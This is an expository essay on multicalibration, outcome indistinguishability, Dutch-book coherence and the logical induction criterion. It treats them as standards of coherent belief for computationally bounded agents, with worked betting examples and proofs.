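# Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability as standards of coherence for bounded agents

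## Predictions, bets and efficient tests

Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability are standards from theoretical computer science for judging probabilistic predictions. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* because they worried about fairness. An algorithm that scores people for loans or parole can be right on average and still wrong about whole groups. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) introduced the other standard in *Outcome Indistinguishability* while asking what the "probability" of a one-time event could mean. Under both standards, predictions pass if no procedure in a chosen class of efficient computations can find a systematic fault in them.

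Philosophers and statisticians have an older, stricter rule that beliefs are coherent only if no bettor, however clever, can guarantee a profit against them. Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability matter beyond fairness because they might suit bounded agents, which have limited time and memory, better than that rule does.

### Predictions and prices

A population consists of cases, such as borrowers, patients or winter days. For each case, some event will either happen or not. A predictor is a function that gives each case x a number p(x) between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability that the event will happen.

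Each case also has a true rate, r(x), which is the probability of the event given everything in the record of the case. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use these rates as the benchmark for a predictor, but nobody observes them. A bank sees whether a borrower repaid, but not whether the probability of repayment was 0.8 or 0.6. If many borrowers had identical records, the bank could count how many of them repaid. But modern records are so detailed that often no two match, and then, as Dwork and colleagues point out, there is nothing to count. They imagine that Nature picks a probability for each individual and then draws the outcome, and they allow that all of these probabilities may be 0 or 1. Outcomes alone cannot show whether they are. A fully determined world can look random to an observer with limited computing power.

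A prediction can also be read as a price. If a ticket pays 1 when the event occurs and nothing otherwise, an agent that predicts 0.6 will buy or sell it at 0.6. If the true rate is 0.7, whoever buys from the agent gains 0.1 on average, and if it is 0.5, whoever sells to the agent gains 0.1 on average. For a true rate r(x) and a prediction p(x), the buyer's average profit is r(x) − p(x) and the seller's is p(x) − r(x). Nobody has to place real bets, because the tickets are only a way to measure a predictor's errors by how much a bettor could earn from them.

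### What calibration misses

Because the true rates can't be observed, we need a requirement on predictions that we can check against outcomes. The classical requirement is calibration, which means that the event occurs in a fraction v of the cases assigned probability v. Formally, if y is 1 when the event occurs and 0 otherwise, then E[y | p(x) = v] = v for every value v that the predictor p uses. For example, it rains on 60% of the days for which a calibrated forecaster announces a 60% chance of rain.

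Suppose a bettor sees only the price of each ticket. At each price v, the bettor chooses a stake b(v) between −1 (sell one ticket) and 1 (buy one ticket), so the average profit is the average of b(p(x)) · (y − p(x)). Gopalan and Hu (2025) prove in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that the largest possible average profit equals the expected calibration error, which is the average distance between a price and the frequency of the event at that price. A predictor is therefore perfectly calibrated exactly when no bettor who sees only its prices can make money on average.

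Calibration protects only against bettors who see nothing but the price. Suppose 1,000 cases fall into two equal groups, with true rates of 0.7 and 0.3, and the predictor assigns 0.5 to every case. About 350 events occur in the first group and 150 in the second, 500 in all, so the predictor is calibrated. Each case has a ticket that sells for the predicted probability and pays 1 if the event occurs. A bettor who sees only the price breaks even whether they buy every ticket or sell every ticket. A bettor who also sees the groups can buy the 500 tickets in the first group for 250 and collect about 350, then sell the 500 tickets in the second group for 250 and pay out about 150. The profit is about 200 on 1,000 tickets, or 0.2 per ticket.

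A predictor that always announces the overall average is perfectly calibrated, as Gopalan and Hu remark, and so is one that announces the true rate of every case. Calibration alone therefore gives no reason to prefer the second. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a lender that assigns every member of a poor community the community's average repayment rate. Its predictions are calibrated for that community, but they harm the members who would have repaid.

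The bettor's gain is also expected rather than guaranteed. Each ticket from the first group has a 0.3 probability of losing the buyer 0.5. Over 1,000 independent tickets, the total gain has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of about 14, so an overall loss is possible but extremely unlikely. Pricing an event and its opposite at 0.5 each is consistent with the laws of probability, even though the prices are inaccurate.

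We can't repair this by requiring that no bettor profit, whatever that bettor sees, because no forecaster could meet that requirement. A deliberately artificial example from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues shows why. A year ahead, a forecaster gives each of ten winter days in a city a 0.8 chance of rain, and it then rains on eight of them. Someone who had bought tickets for exactly those eight days and sold tickets for the other two would have made 3.2, but nothing distinguished the wet days from the dry ones beforehand. Protecting every conceivable subgroup of a population would take essentially perfect predictions, which no one can learn from a small sample of outcomes. Their answer, multicalibration, is to hold a predictor responsible only for groups that someone could have identified efficiently from the data at hand, so what it requires depends on what counts as efficient.

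### Efficient procedures

Complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory and other resources problems require, defines "efficient" precisely. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) explains the definition for outsiders. A procedure is efficient, or runs in polynomial time, if its number of steps never exceeds some fixed polynomial in the input length n, such as n² or n³. It is inefficient if the number of steps grows exponentially, like 2ⁿ. The schoolbook method multiplies two n-digit numbers in about n² steps. Nobody knows an efficient method for the reverse problem, finding the prime factors of an n-digit number, on an ordinary computer. When Aaronson wrote, most of the cryptography on the internet relied on this difference in difficulty.

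The line between polynomial and exponential time is attractive because it hardly depends on the details of the machine. But it counts a procedure that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps as inefficient and one that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps as efficient, although the first is faster in practice. Aaronson grants this but says that such cases have turned out to be rare enough for theorists to tolerate. Another fault matters more for beliefs about particular things. Polynomial time describes how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, so it puts no constraint on any single finite problem. Computing perfect play on the ordinary chessboard might take about 10⁶⁰ steps, but that number is a constant and therefore trivially a polynomial.

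Circuit size is a better measure for finite problems. A circuit is a fixed network of elementary logic operations (AND, OR, NOT) that works on records of one fixed length, and its size is the number of operations in it. Checking whether a borrower has four particular attributes takes three ANDs. We can then consider all tests of size at most 10,000, for example, and measure predictors on the same scale. In the example with rates 0.7 and 0.3, if the group is an entry in the record, the bettor who earns 0.2 per ticket needs a circuit of size zero or one, depending on how one counts, so limited computation does not excuse the predictor's error.

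### A bit that is worth one half

A more interesting case is when the groups exist and the information that separates them is available, but nobody can process it in time. Goldreich (2008) illustrates this in *Pseudorandom Generators* with a coin flip. Alice flips a coin, and Bob must guess the result before it lands. If he guesses before the flip, he is right half the time. If he guesses while the coin is spinning, its motion already determines the result, but he doesn't know the motion precisely, so he still does no better than half. Even with instruments that measure the motion exactly, he does no better if he can't finish the calculation before the coin lands. The coin stops being random for Bob only when the instruments feed a powerful enough computer. On this view, randomness depends on the observer's information and computing power.

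The formal notion is computational indistinguishability, which compares two sources of strings whose length grows with n. A distinguisher is a procedure that reads a string and answers 0 or 1, and its advantage is the difference between how often it answers 1 on strings from one source and on strings from the other. The two sources are computationally indistinguishable if the advantage of every polynomial-time distinguisher shrinks faster than 1/nᵏ for every positive integer k. Strings from a source are pseudorandom if they are computationally indistinguishable from fair coin tosses. Indistinguishable sources may still be very different, and an observer with unlimited time might separate them easily.

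Goldreich also shows how to build a single bit of this kind from a one-way function f, which is easy to compute and hard to reverse on typical inputs. Someone draws a secret string s of n bits and a selection of positions in it, both at random, then publishes f(s) and the selection but keeps s secret. The bit is the parity of s at the selected positions, which is 1 if they hold an odd number of ones and 0 if they hold an even number. With s = 10110 and positions 1, 2 and 4, the selected bits are 1, 0 and 1, so the parity is 0. No polynomial-time procedure given only the published material can guess the parity noticeably more often than half the time. Yet if f never sends two strings to the same value, the published material fixes the parity completely, and trying all 2ⁿ candidates for s will find it.

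Suppose an agent sets prices for tickets on this bit. Each case is one published pair, and the event is that the parity is 1, so every true rate is 0 or 1. If the agent prices every ticket at 0.5, a bettor who guesses right with frequency 1/2 + δ wins 0.5 on each right guess and loses 0.5 on each wrong one, for an average profit of (1/2 + δ)/2 − (1/2 − δ)/2 = δ. (In the earlier example, the bettor who saw the groups was right 70% of the time and earned 0.2.) A patient bettor who searches all the candidates has δ = 1/2. For an efficient bettor, δ is smaller than the reciprocal of any polynomial, so even a polynomial number of tickets yields almost nothing in total, and 0.5 is a fair price among efficient bettors. Dwork and colleagues reach the same conclusion about prediction. If half of the individuals have rate 1 and half have rate 0, and no efficient observer can tell which are which, then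 0.5 for everyone is the best feasible estimate, and such an observer would not notice if fair coin tosses replaced the real outcomes.

The predictor that assigns 0.5 to everyone is calibrated in both examples, though the true rates lie further from 0.5 in the second. It is a bad predictor in one example and a defensible one in the other because the groups differ in how much computation it takes to identify them.

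The argument applies to a population of bits but fails for a single fixed bit, because one of two trivial programs, "always answer 1" or "always answer 0", guesses that bit perfectly. Guessing can be hard only when one procedure must handle many randomly drawn cases.

Pseudorandom generators, which are efficient procedures that stretch a short random string into a longer pseudorandom one, exist if and only if one-way functions do. Most theorists believe that both exist, and modern cryptography relies on this assumption, but nobody has proved it. A proof would settle the field's most famous open problem by showing that P ≠ NP, roughly that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Goldreich notes that if generators may use unlimited computation, one can prove without this assumption that some of them produce strings that no circuit of less than exponential size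 can distinguish from random ones.

### Beliefs and their consequences

If an agent knows the function f, the value f(s) and the selected positions, its beliefs logically determine the parity. By the older rule, it should price the ticket at 0 or 1, and if it chooses 0.5 it is certain to lose money to anyone who has done the search and bets against it. Few people would call the agent irrational for choosing 0.5.

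Philosophers call this difficulty the problem of logical omniscience. In standard formal accounts of knowledge, a person who knows some facts also knows all their logical consequences, but no real person does. Aaronson gives the example that he knows the rules of chess but not whether White has a forced win. He takes a sharper example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Most people can check that 43 × 37 = 1591, and far fewer can name the prime factors of 1591, even though the two answers have the same content. Aaronson suggests asking which infinite families of questions an agent can answer quickly, instead of which single facts it knows. This fits well with judging a predictor over a population of cases.

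He concedes that it also brings a difficulty. The question of whether 432,150 is composite belongs both to a family that people find very hard, questions about large numbers in general, and to one they find very easy, questions about large numbers ending in 0. Someone has to choose the family, or the class of tests, before it makes sense to say that the agent has done as well as it could. Even then, it is not obvious that passing the tests has much to do with coherence in its older sense, which leaves open what should count as coherent belief for an agent that cannot compute everything its beliefs imply.

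## The view that coherent beliefs allow no sure loss

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti arrived at the older rule independently, Ramsey in an essay published in 1931 and de Finetti in 1937. Both measured belief by the prices at which an agent will buy or sell tickets on events. The agent can set any one price freely, but if the prices together violate the laws of probability, a bettor can assemble a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that loses the agent money however events turn out. Such a set is called a Dutch book, and prices are coherent if no Dutch book against them exists.

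### A book against three prices

Suppose several candidates are running for one office. An agent prices a win for A at 0.4, a win for B at 0.5, and "A or B wins" at 0.8. Since A and B can't both win, the last price should be 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 under the laws of probability. A bettor sells the agent a ticket on A for 0.4 and a ticket on B for 0.5, then buys a ticket on "A or B wins" from the agent for 0.8. The agent has paid 0.9 and received 0.8, so it is down 0.1 before the vote.

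| Winner | Agent collects on A and B | Agent pays on "A or B" | Agent's final balance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 | −0.1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Someone else | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |

If the agent had priced "A or B" at 0.95 instead, the bettor would reverse all three bets and gain 0.05. The guaranteed profit is the difference between the price of the disjunction and the sum of the two separate prices, so only exact additivity removes it. Violating the remaining axioms also guarantees a loss, and the arguments are shorter. An agent that prices a ticket at 1.1 will pay 1.1 for a ticket that returns at most 1, and an agent that prices an event that is certain to happen at 0.9 will sell for 0.9 a ticket on which it must pay 1.

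The converse theorem rules out a Dutch book against prices that come from a probability distribution. Without it, the threat of a sure loss would give little reason to prefer coherent prices, since every set of prices might be open to one. Suppose each possible outcome has a nonnegative weight, the weights add up to 1, and the price pᵢ of each event Eᵢ is the total weight of the outcomes in which it occurs. The agent buys sᵢ tickets on each event, with sᵢ negative for tickets it sells. Its gain is the sum of sᵢ(yᵢ − pᵢ), where yᵢ is 1 if Eᵢ occurs and 0 otherwise. The weighted average of yᵢ over all outcomes is pᵢ, so the average gain is zero, which would be impossible if the agent lost in every outcome. Together, the two theorems show that prices avoid a Dutch book exactly when they obey the probability axioms.

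The standard is attractive because it assumes little. When a bettor earned 0.2 per ticket against the predictor that gave 0.5 to everyone, the profit depended on the true rates being 0.7 and 0.3, and it was reliable only over many cases. The bettor in the election needs no opinion about the candidates and is certain to profit from a single election. The standard therefore suits events that happen once, with no need to imagine a population of similar ones. The argument also doesn't require anyone to exploit the agent, because the loss only reveals an inconsistency in its prices. Ramsey's diagnosis was that such an agent lets its choices depend on how the options are worded. A ticket on A together with a ticket on B is worth exactly what a ticket on "A or B" is worth, yet the agent buys the pair at 0.9 and sells the single ticket at 0.8.

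One objection is that sensible people refuse bets, whereas the proof assumes an agent that will trade any combination of tickets at its prices and values money in strict proportion to the amount. In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, the statistician Good (1950) pointed out that an extra unit of money is usually worth slightly less than the one before, so an even-money bet on an even chance isn't worth taking. This effect is negligible for small stakes, which are all the argument needs. Good started from degrees of belief rather than bets, and called a body of beliefs reasonable if reasoning from it with the rules of probability leads to no contradiction. On his account, the rules also let someone who has settled on some probabilities deduce others. He accepted that two reasonable people could disagree.

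### Rain in the desert

Coherent beliefs can be far from the observed frequencies. A forecaster in a desert could announce a 0.9 chance of rain every day and treat the days as independent, pricing "no rain" at 0.1 and "rain today and tomorrow" at 0.81. These prices come from a probability distribution, so they are coherent. If it rains on 5 days in a year, someone who sold the forecaster a ticket each day, paying 1 if it rained, has taken in 328.5 and paid out 5. This isn't a Dutch book, since it might have rained every day. The forecaster also doesn't learn from the year's weather, because under independence its price for rain tomorrow is still 0.9 after any number of dry days.

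This forecaster badly fails the calibration test, and a bettor who sees only its prices earns almost 0.89 per ticket. Ramsey would not have seen this as an objection to his view. He separated the logic of consistency from the logic of truth, and consistent beliefs can be false, just as a person can reason correctly from false premises. Good wanted the Meteorological Office to offer odds with its forecasts. That would soon have bankrupted the desert forecaster, but bettors would have won through experience of the weather, not by exploiting an inconsistency in its prices.

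### As sure as of one plus one

The desert forecaster shows that coherence can be too easy, but it can also be far too hard. Whenever A implies B, a coherent agent must price B at least as high as A. Otherwise a bettor could sell it A, buy B from it at the lower price, and rely on B to pay whenever A does. If A is "1 + 1 = 2" and B is any theorem of mathematics, then A implies B, because B is true in every possible case. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) concludes that a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of every theorem as of 1 + 1 = 2. The paper distinguishes two reasons someone might not know what a familiar program will output. They may not have seen the input, in which case only observation will help, or they may know the input and the program but not have had time to work out the result, in which case thinking will help. Standard probability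 theory can represent only the first kind of ignorance.

Good had already seen the problem, using the proposition that the millionth figure of π is a 7. Nobody had calculated that figure when he wrote, and he thought it natural, at least for betting, to put the probability at about 1/10. But the proposition is either provable or disprovable, so under his own theory the probability could only be 0 or 1, and he called it unfortunate that he had to reject the sensible answer. Computers have since calculated the figure, and it isn't a 7. By the strict standard, the only coherent price in 1950 for a ticket paying 1 if the proposition was true was therefore 0. An agent that paid 0.1 for the ticket was certain to lose 0.1, although nobody could have known that at the time.

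*Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking, 2012; first published in 1967) opens with a remark by the statistician Leonard Savage that anyone who has to risk money on a remote digit of π would need to compute the digit to comply with the theory of personal probability, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Suppose a ticket that pays 1 if the digit is a 7 is priced at 0.1. Someone who knew the digit could buy the ticket when it is a 7, which happens about one time in ten, and gain 0.9, and otherwise sell it and gain 0.1. The average gain is 0.18, so a calculation that costs more than that isn't worth doing. But the theory can't be used to decide against it, because it describes only agents who have already done every calculation.

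### The cost of checking

Checking prices for consistency takes a lot of computation even when, unlike prices for digits of π, they involve no real mathematics and concern only plain facts joined by "and", "or" and "not". *Probabilistic Satisfiability* (Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou, 1988) studies a problem posed by the computer scientist Nils Nilsson. An agent has prices for m statements about n yes-or-no facts, and the question is whether any probability distribution yields all of these prices at once. In Nilsson's small example, the price of A is 0.8, the price of B is 0.3, and the price of "A or B" is 0.6. No distribution yields these prices, because "A or B" can't be less likely than A. In general, the facts can turn out in 2ⁿ ways, which is about 10³⁰ for 100 facts.

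If the prices are coherent, there is always a short proof that they are. Georgakopoulos and colleagues show that m + 1 of the possible outcomes, with suitable weights, are enough to reproduce m prices, so 51 outcomes suffice for 50 statements, and anyone who has the list can check it quickly. Deciding whether such a list exists is NP-complete, which means that a fast general method for it would give one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, so none exists if P ≠ NP. When every price is 1, the prices are coherent exactly when all the statements can be true together, and deciding that is the standard example of an NP-complete problem. This special case becomes easy if each statement mentions at most two facts, but deciding whether prices in general are coherent stays NP-complete even then.

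They prove this with the colouring of maps (strictly, of networks). Suppose an agent considers each country on a map equally likely to be red, green or blue, so it prices each colour at 1/3, and is certain that no country has two colours and no two neighbours share one. Each of these beliefs looks harmless and involves at most two facts. If three colours are enough for the map, the beliefs are coherent, because the agent can take one legal colouring and the two others that come from rotating its colours, and give each a probability of 1/3. If three colours aren't enough, no probability distribution fits the beliefs. So an agent that could always check its coherence could also tell whether any map has a legal colouring with three colours, and that problem is NP-complete.

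France, Germany, Belgium and Luxembourg all border one another, so the beliefs are incoherent on their map, and a bettor can make a Dutch book with ten tickets. The bettor sells the agent one ticket for each country, such as "France is red", at 1/3 each, and one for each pair, such as "France and Germany are not both red", at 1 each. The agent pays 7⅓ in all. It gets back 7 if one or two of the countries are red and less otherwise, so it always loses money.

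On a large map, such a Dutch book may be hard to find and hard to recognise. The algorithm of Georgakopoulos and colleagues relies on a theorem about linear inequalities that amounts to the full Dutch-book theorem, though they don't discuss bets. Under this theorem, either some distribution yields the prices, or some list of stakes loses the agent money in every outcome. Confirming that a proposed list does this requires finding the agent's best outcome, which is another NP-complete problem, and their algorithm repeatedly calls a solver for it. A bettor with limited computing power may therefore hold a Dutch book without being able to tell that the profit is guaranteed.

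These results concern the worst case. A polynomial-time method exists when each statement involves at most two facts and the links between facts form a tree. The agent in these problems also already has its prices and wants to know whether they are coherent. An agent that is free to choose its prices can be coherent with very little computation. It picks one way the facts might turn out, prices every statement that would then be true at 1, and prices all the others at 0. Every tautology gets a price of 1, although the agent need not recognise any of them. This agent is a more extreme version of the desert forecaster. Coherence takes much more computation when an agent also wants its prices to respect what it has learned, such as that neighbouring countries have different colours.

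No program can produce coherent prices, even dogmatic ones, for all the sentences of arithmetic while giving the axioms a price of 1. Such a program could be used to label every sentence true or false without contradicting the axioms, by going through the sentences in order and each time choosing a label that is reasonably likely given the labels already chosen. Logicians proved long ago that no program can do this.

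### Relaxing the standard

Good proposed a repair in the same short passage as the example of the digit of π. His original axiom gave equivalent propositions equal probabilities, and the new one does so only "if you have seen" that they are equivalent. A theorem then has probability 1 from the moment it is proved, and beliefs that clash with the proof become unreasonable only then. Good believed that the change would leave the rest of his theory much as it was and would be useful in practice. He noted that applied mathematicians commonly assume that a sequence is near its limit because the last three terms are close together, and that chess players take similar risks to save time.

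Hacking went further and changed the notion of possibility. In the usual theory, an outcome is possible if logic allows it. For Hacking, an outcome is possible for a person if that person doesn't know it to be false, and people may not know even an immediate consequence of what they know because they have never made the inference. The prices for A and B then have to add up to the price for "A or B" only when the agent knows that A and B exclude each other. Suppose the agent with prices of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8 thinks that A and B might share the office. If they did, it would collect 2 on its tickets, pay out 1, and finish 0.9 ahead. As far as it knows, the three bets aren't a sure loss, so it hasn't violated Hacking's standard.

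Both proposals allow an agent to assign probability 1/10 to the digit of π, but they also allow it to assign 0.9 to "this digit is a 7" for every remote digit and divide the remaining 0.1 among the other nine values, since this violates nothing that it has seen or knows. Garrabrant and colleagues point out more generally that relaxing the rule until someone has proved an implication leaves open what the probabilities should be before then. A worse problem is that an agent that never thinks always meets these standards, because it never discovers an inconsistency.

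Defenders of the strict standard can reply that an unreachable ideal may still be the right thing to aim at, just as accountants' mistakes are no reason to loosen the rules of arithmetic. Garrabrant and colleagues trace the idea that an agent's beliefs should be coherent given unlimited time to think to the logician Haim Gaifman, in 1964. But they point out that this puts almost no constraint on the agent's beliefs at any given moment. Until it runs a program, the agent could be certain both that the program will output 0 and that it will output 1, and still be coherent in the limit. They want beliefs to be approximately coherent along the way.

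The size of the loss that the strict standard counts as certain is a poor measure of how closely an agent approximates that standard, as the digits of π show. Suppose an agent prices tickets on all ten possible values of a remote digit, and a bettor who knows the digit can buy or sell up to one ticket on each. If every price is 0.1, the bettor gains 0.9 by buying the winning ticket and another 0.9 by selling the other nine, so the agent loses 1.8. If the agent instead picks a value at random and prices it at 1 and the rest at 0, it loses nothing one time in ten and 2 otherwise, which also averages 1.8. Any ten prices that add up to 1 give the same average loss if the digits turn up equally often. By this measure, an agent that spreads its prices evenly because it doesn't know the digit is no closer to the ideal than one that guesses. The measure begins to separate them only when the bettor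 is limited too. Against a bettor who can't compute the digit either, the agent with equal prices loses nothing on average, while the guesser still loses 1.8. Garrabrant and colleagues build their criterion on such a limit by considering only traders whose strategies run in polynomial time.

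## The view that no efficient trader should profit without limit

The logical induction criterion keeps the bets of the Dutch-book argument but restricts the bettors. Garrabrant and colleagues require that no efficient trader can gain without limit from an agent's prices while risking only a limited loss. The agent may price a claim about a remote digit of π at 0.1 and lose money to someone who has computed the digit, but it cannot forever repeat a mistake that an efficient procedure could detect and bet against. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes the limit on losses as a finite tolerance for risk. This limit excludes gamblers who cover each loss by borrowing more for a larger bet.

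### Shares in sentences

Every day the agent posts prices for sentences in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Sentences can express conjectures about prime numbers, or claims about a program's output or the agent's own prices. The agent can revise any price the next day, but a single program must generate the whole sequence of price lists.

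Garrabrant and colleagues model the slow arrival of proofs with a deductive process, a program that releases a finite set of sentences each day and never withdraws one. In their standard example, the sentences released by day n are all the theorems of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that have a proof of at most n characters. The agent sees these theorems and must set good prices for sentences that won't be proved until much later.

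A trader may hold shares in sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted, so we need a way to value those shares. A world is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes all the sentences released so far true and follows the usual rules for "and", "or" and "not". A world in which the same digit of π is both a 7 and an 8 is plausible until a released theorem excludes it. Plausibility in this sense resembles Hacking's notion of possibility, except that Hacking's agent may overlook even simple inferences with "and" and "or".

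### Traders and exploitation

A trader's order for day n can depend on all prices through day n. Its program has time polynomial in n to write out a strategy, which is a formula that turns prices into numbers of shares to buy or sell. One simple strategy compares the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation and, if they differ by d, buys d shares of the cheaper and sells d shares of the more expensive. If the prices are 0.5 and 0.6, it buys 0.1 shares of one, sells 0.1 shares of the other, and gains 0.01, whatever the sentence means and whether or not it is true.

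Limiting traders to polynomial time is convenient but not essential. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a stricter limit, such as n² steps, would give less capable agents that run faster.

A trader's net worth on a given day, in a given plausible world, is its cash plus what its shares would be worth if that world were the real one. A trader exploits the agent's prices if its net worth, over all days and the worlds plausible on each day, is bounded below but not above. An agent satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits its prices, and its sequence of price lists is then called a logical inductor.

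Suppose the agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.5 every day, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the deductive process releases the theorem, the shares are worthless in some plausible world, so the trader could have lost 0.5 on each share. Once the theorem is out, each share is worth 1 in every plausible world, and the trader's net worth grows by 0.5 a day forever. The trader exploits the agent because it can gain without limit while risking only a limited loss.

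A trader can also profit from sentences that are never proved or refuted. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but settle neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares of A at 0.2 and ten of B at 0.3, for a total of 5. Once "A or B" is proved, at least one of the two is true in every remaining world, so the shares are worth at least 10.

The trader's gain need not be certain. If the agent's price for a sentence falls towards 0, a trader can buy one share when the price drops below 1/2, another below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on. It never spends more than 1 in total but accumulates shares without limit. If the axioms can't refute the sentence, some plausible world always makes it true, and in such worlds the trader's net worth has no upper bound. The price of a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute therefore can't tend to 0 or, by a similar argument, to 1. This rules out an agent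 that achieves coherence simply by pricing every sentence at 0 or 1.

### Why strategies must be continuous

Strategies react to the day's prices, and the agent sets those prices in response to the strategies. This circularity can lead to a paradox when sentences are about the agent's own prices. For each day n, standard methods for self-reference in logic give a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 0.5. Suppose a trader could buy a share of it whenever the price is below 0.5 and sell a share otherwise. At a price of 0.4, the sentence would be true and the trader would gain 0.6 by buying, while at 0.5 it would be false and the trader would gain 0.5 by selling. The trader would gain at least 0.5 at any price, and with a new sentence each day its profit would grow without limit, so no agent could satisfy the criterion.

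Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require strategies to vary continuously with prices. They allow formulas built from prices and rational numbers by addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two numbers, and a form of division in which the divisor is always at least 1. A continuous version of the trader might buy one share at prices up to 0.49, sell one share at prices from 0.51, and change gradually between the two, doing nothing at 0.5. The agent can then post 0.5 and lose nothing. In general, a continuous strategy that buys a sentence at one price and sells it at another must do neither at some price in between. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret continuity as a limit on traders' precision, because a small enough change in a price makes almost no difference to what a trader does.

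The same reasoning works for any rational threshold p strictly between 0 and 1. If each day has a sentence that is true exactly when its price that day is below p, those prices converge to p. At a threshold of 0.8, the prices are so close to 0.8 that no efficient trader can tell which side they are on, and the sentences look true about 80% of the time. *Logical Induction* compares this to a friend with a precise brain scanner asking how confident you are that, at ten tomorrow morning, you will be less than 80% confident of this very claim. If you become sure that the claim is true, it becomes false, and if you become sure that it is false, it becomes true, so your confidence is driven towards 80%.

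Such sentences are a logical counterpart of an opponent who chooses the outcome after seeing the forecast. Garrabrant and colleagues say it is fairly easy to show that an agent needs something like continuity to have accurate beliefs about its own prices.

### Finding the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every deductive process, some program satisfies the criterion. They construct such a program from a market maker, a budgeter and a trading firm.

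The market maker finds prices at which one given trader gains almost nothing. To the price of each sentence the trader deals in that day, it adds the number of shares the trader would buy at the current prices, or subtracts the number the trader would sell, and it cuts the result off at 0 and 1. This adjustment is a continuous map from a cube to itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one point unchanged. At this fixed point, the trader buys only sentences priced at 1 and sells only sentences priced at 0, because any other trade would move the price. Neither kind of trade can make a profit in any world.

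For example, if a trader buys 0.3 − p shares of a sentence at price p (selling when this is negative), the adjustment moves every price to 0.3, which is the fixed point. If a trader buys one share at any price, the only fixed point is 1. The exact fixed point may not be a rational number, so the program searches lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ on day n in any world. The trader's total gain over all days therefore stays below 1.

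Given a budget b, the budgeter scales down each day's order so that the trader can't lose more than b in any plausible world, and it stops the trader if the unscaled orders would already have lost b or more. Orders that never come near the limit go through unchanged. The budgeter also lets proofs influence prices, because a trader that buys a sentence before it is proved can risk more afterward, and so move prices more. For example, a trader with a budget of 1 that has paid 0.8 for two shares in a sentence has 0.2 left to lose. If the deductive process then releases the sentence as a theorem, the shares are worth 2, and the trader can risk 2.2.

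The trading firm combines all the efficient traders into one. No algorithm can decide in general whether a program runs in polynomial time, so the firm lists every pairing of a program with a polynomial and stops each program when it reaches the time limit set by its polynomial. This list includes every efficient trader. Trader number k starts on day k, in copies with budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the copy with budget b has its trades scaled by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. Even if every copy lost its whole budget, the firm would lose only 2 in total.

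The algorithm, LIA, runs the market maker against the trading firm every day. If some efficient trader could exploit the resulting prices, one of its copies in the firm would have a large enough budget to gain without limit too. The firm receives a fixed fraction of that copy's gains and loses at most 2 in total on all the others, so the firm would also gain without limit. But the market maker keeps the firm's total gains below 1, so no such trader exists.

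### Running time and convergence

Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm for clarity, not speed. They don't state a running time, because it depends on the order in which the program goes through traders and candidate prices. The search is slow, since if the firm deals in m sentences on some day, the program may have to check each candidate price list against all 2ᵐ combinations of truth values. Garrabrant and colleagues expect that an agent can settle its prices sooner if it computes more each day, but they leave how much sooner as an open problem.

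"Logical Induction" proves that, although the price of every theorem tends to 1, no program can calculate how long this might take for a logical inductor whose axioms are strong enough to describe computer programs. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the price must be within that margin of 1 if the sentence is provable. We could then decide whether any given sentence is provable by running two searches side by side. One looks for a proof. The other looks for a margin and a day, later than the calculated one, on which the price is more than that margin below 1. If the sentence is provable, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its price tends to a limit below 1, so the second search succeeds. But no program can decide provability for such axioms, so the supposed program can't exist.

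### What the agent must learn

The following results hold for any agent that satisfies the criterion, however the agent computes its prices. They assume that the axioms are consistent and that the deductive process eventually rules out exactly the worlds that contradict them.

The price of every sentence converges, and the limiting prices are coherent. They are 1 for every theorem and 0 for every sentence the axioms refute, and if sentences A and B exclude each other, the price of "A or B" is the sum of their prices. If a price kept moving between 0.4 and 0.6 instead of converging, a trader could buy one share at the lower price, sell it at the higher price, and repeat this forever without holding more than one share. Similarly, if the limiting prices were not additive, a trader could wait until the prices had nearly settled and then place the three bets of the election example every day.

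This doesn't conflict with the fact that no program can produce such prices for arithmetic, because the agent's program produces only the daily lists, and no program computes their limit. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that earlier algorithms were also coherent in the limit. They think the main advantage of their criterion is that prices become reasonable before the proofs arrive.

To make this precise, "Logical Induction" considers sequences of sentences in which a program can write out the nth sentence in time polynomial in n. Writing a sentence can be far easier than finding out whether it is true. One example uses the Ackermann function, whose values Ack(n, n) are 3, 7, 61 and then a number with too many digits to write down. The sentence "digit number Ack(n, n) of π is a 7" stays short as n grows, but soon becomes impossible to check in practice.

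If every sentence in an efficiently computable sequence is a theorem, the agent's price for the nth sentence on day n converges to 1, however long the proofs are. "Logical Induction" compares the agent to G. H. Hardy, who received unproved results from Srinivasa Ramanujan. In the analogy, Hardy verifies enough of the claims to begin trusting new ones whose proofs are far beyond him.

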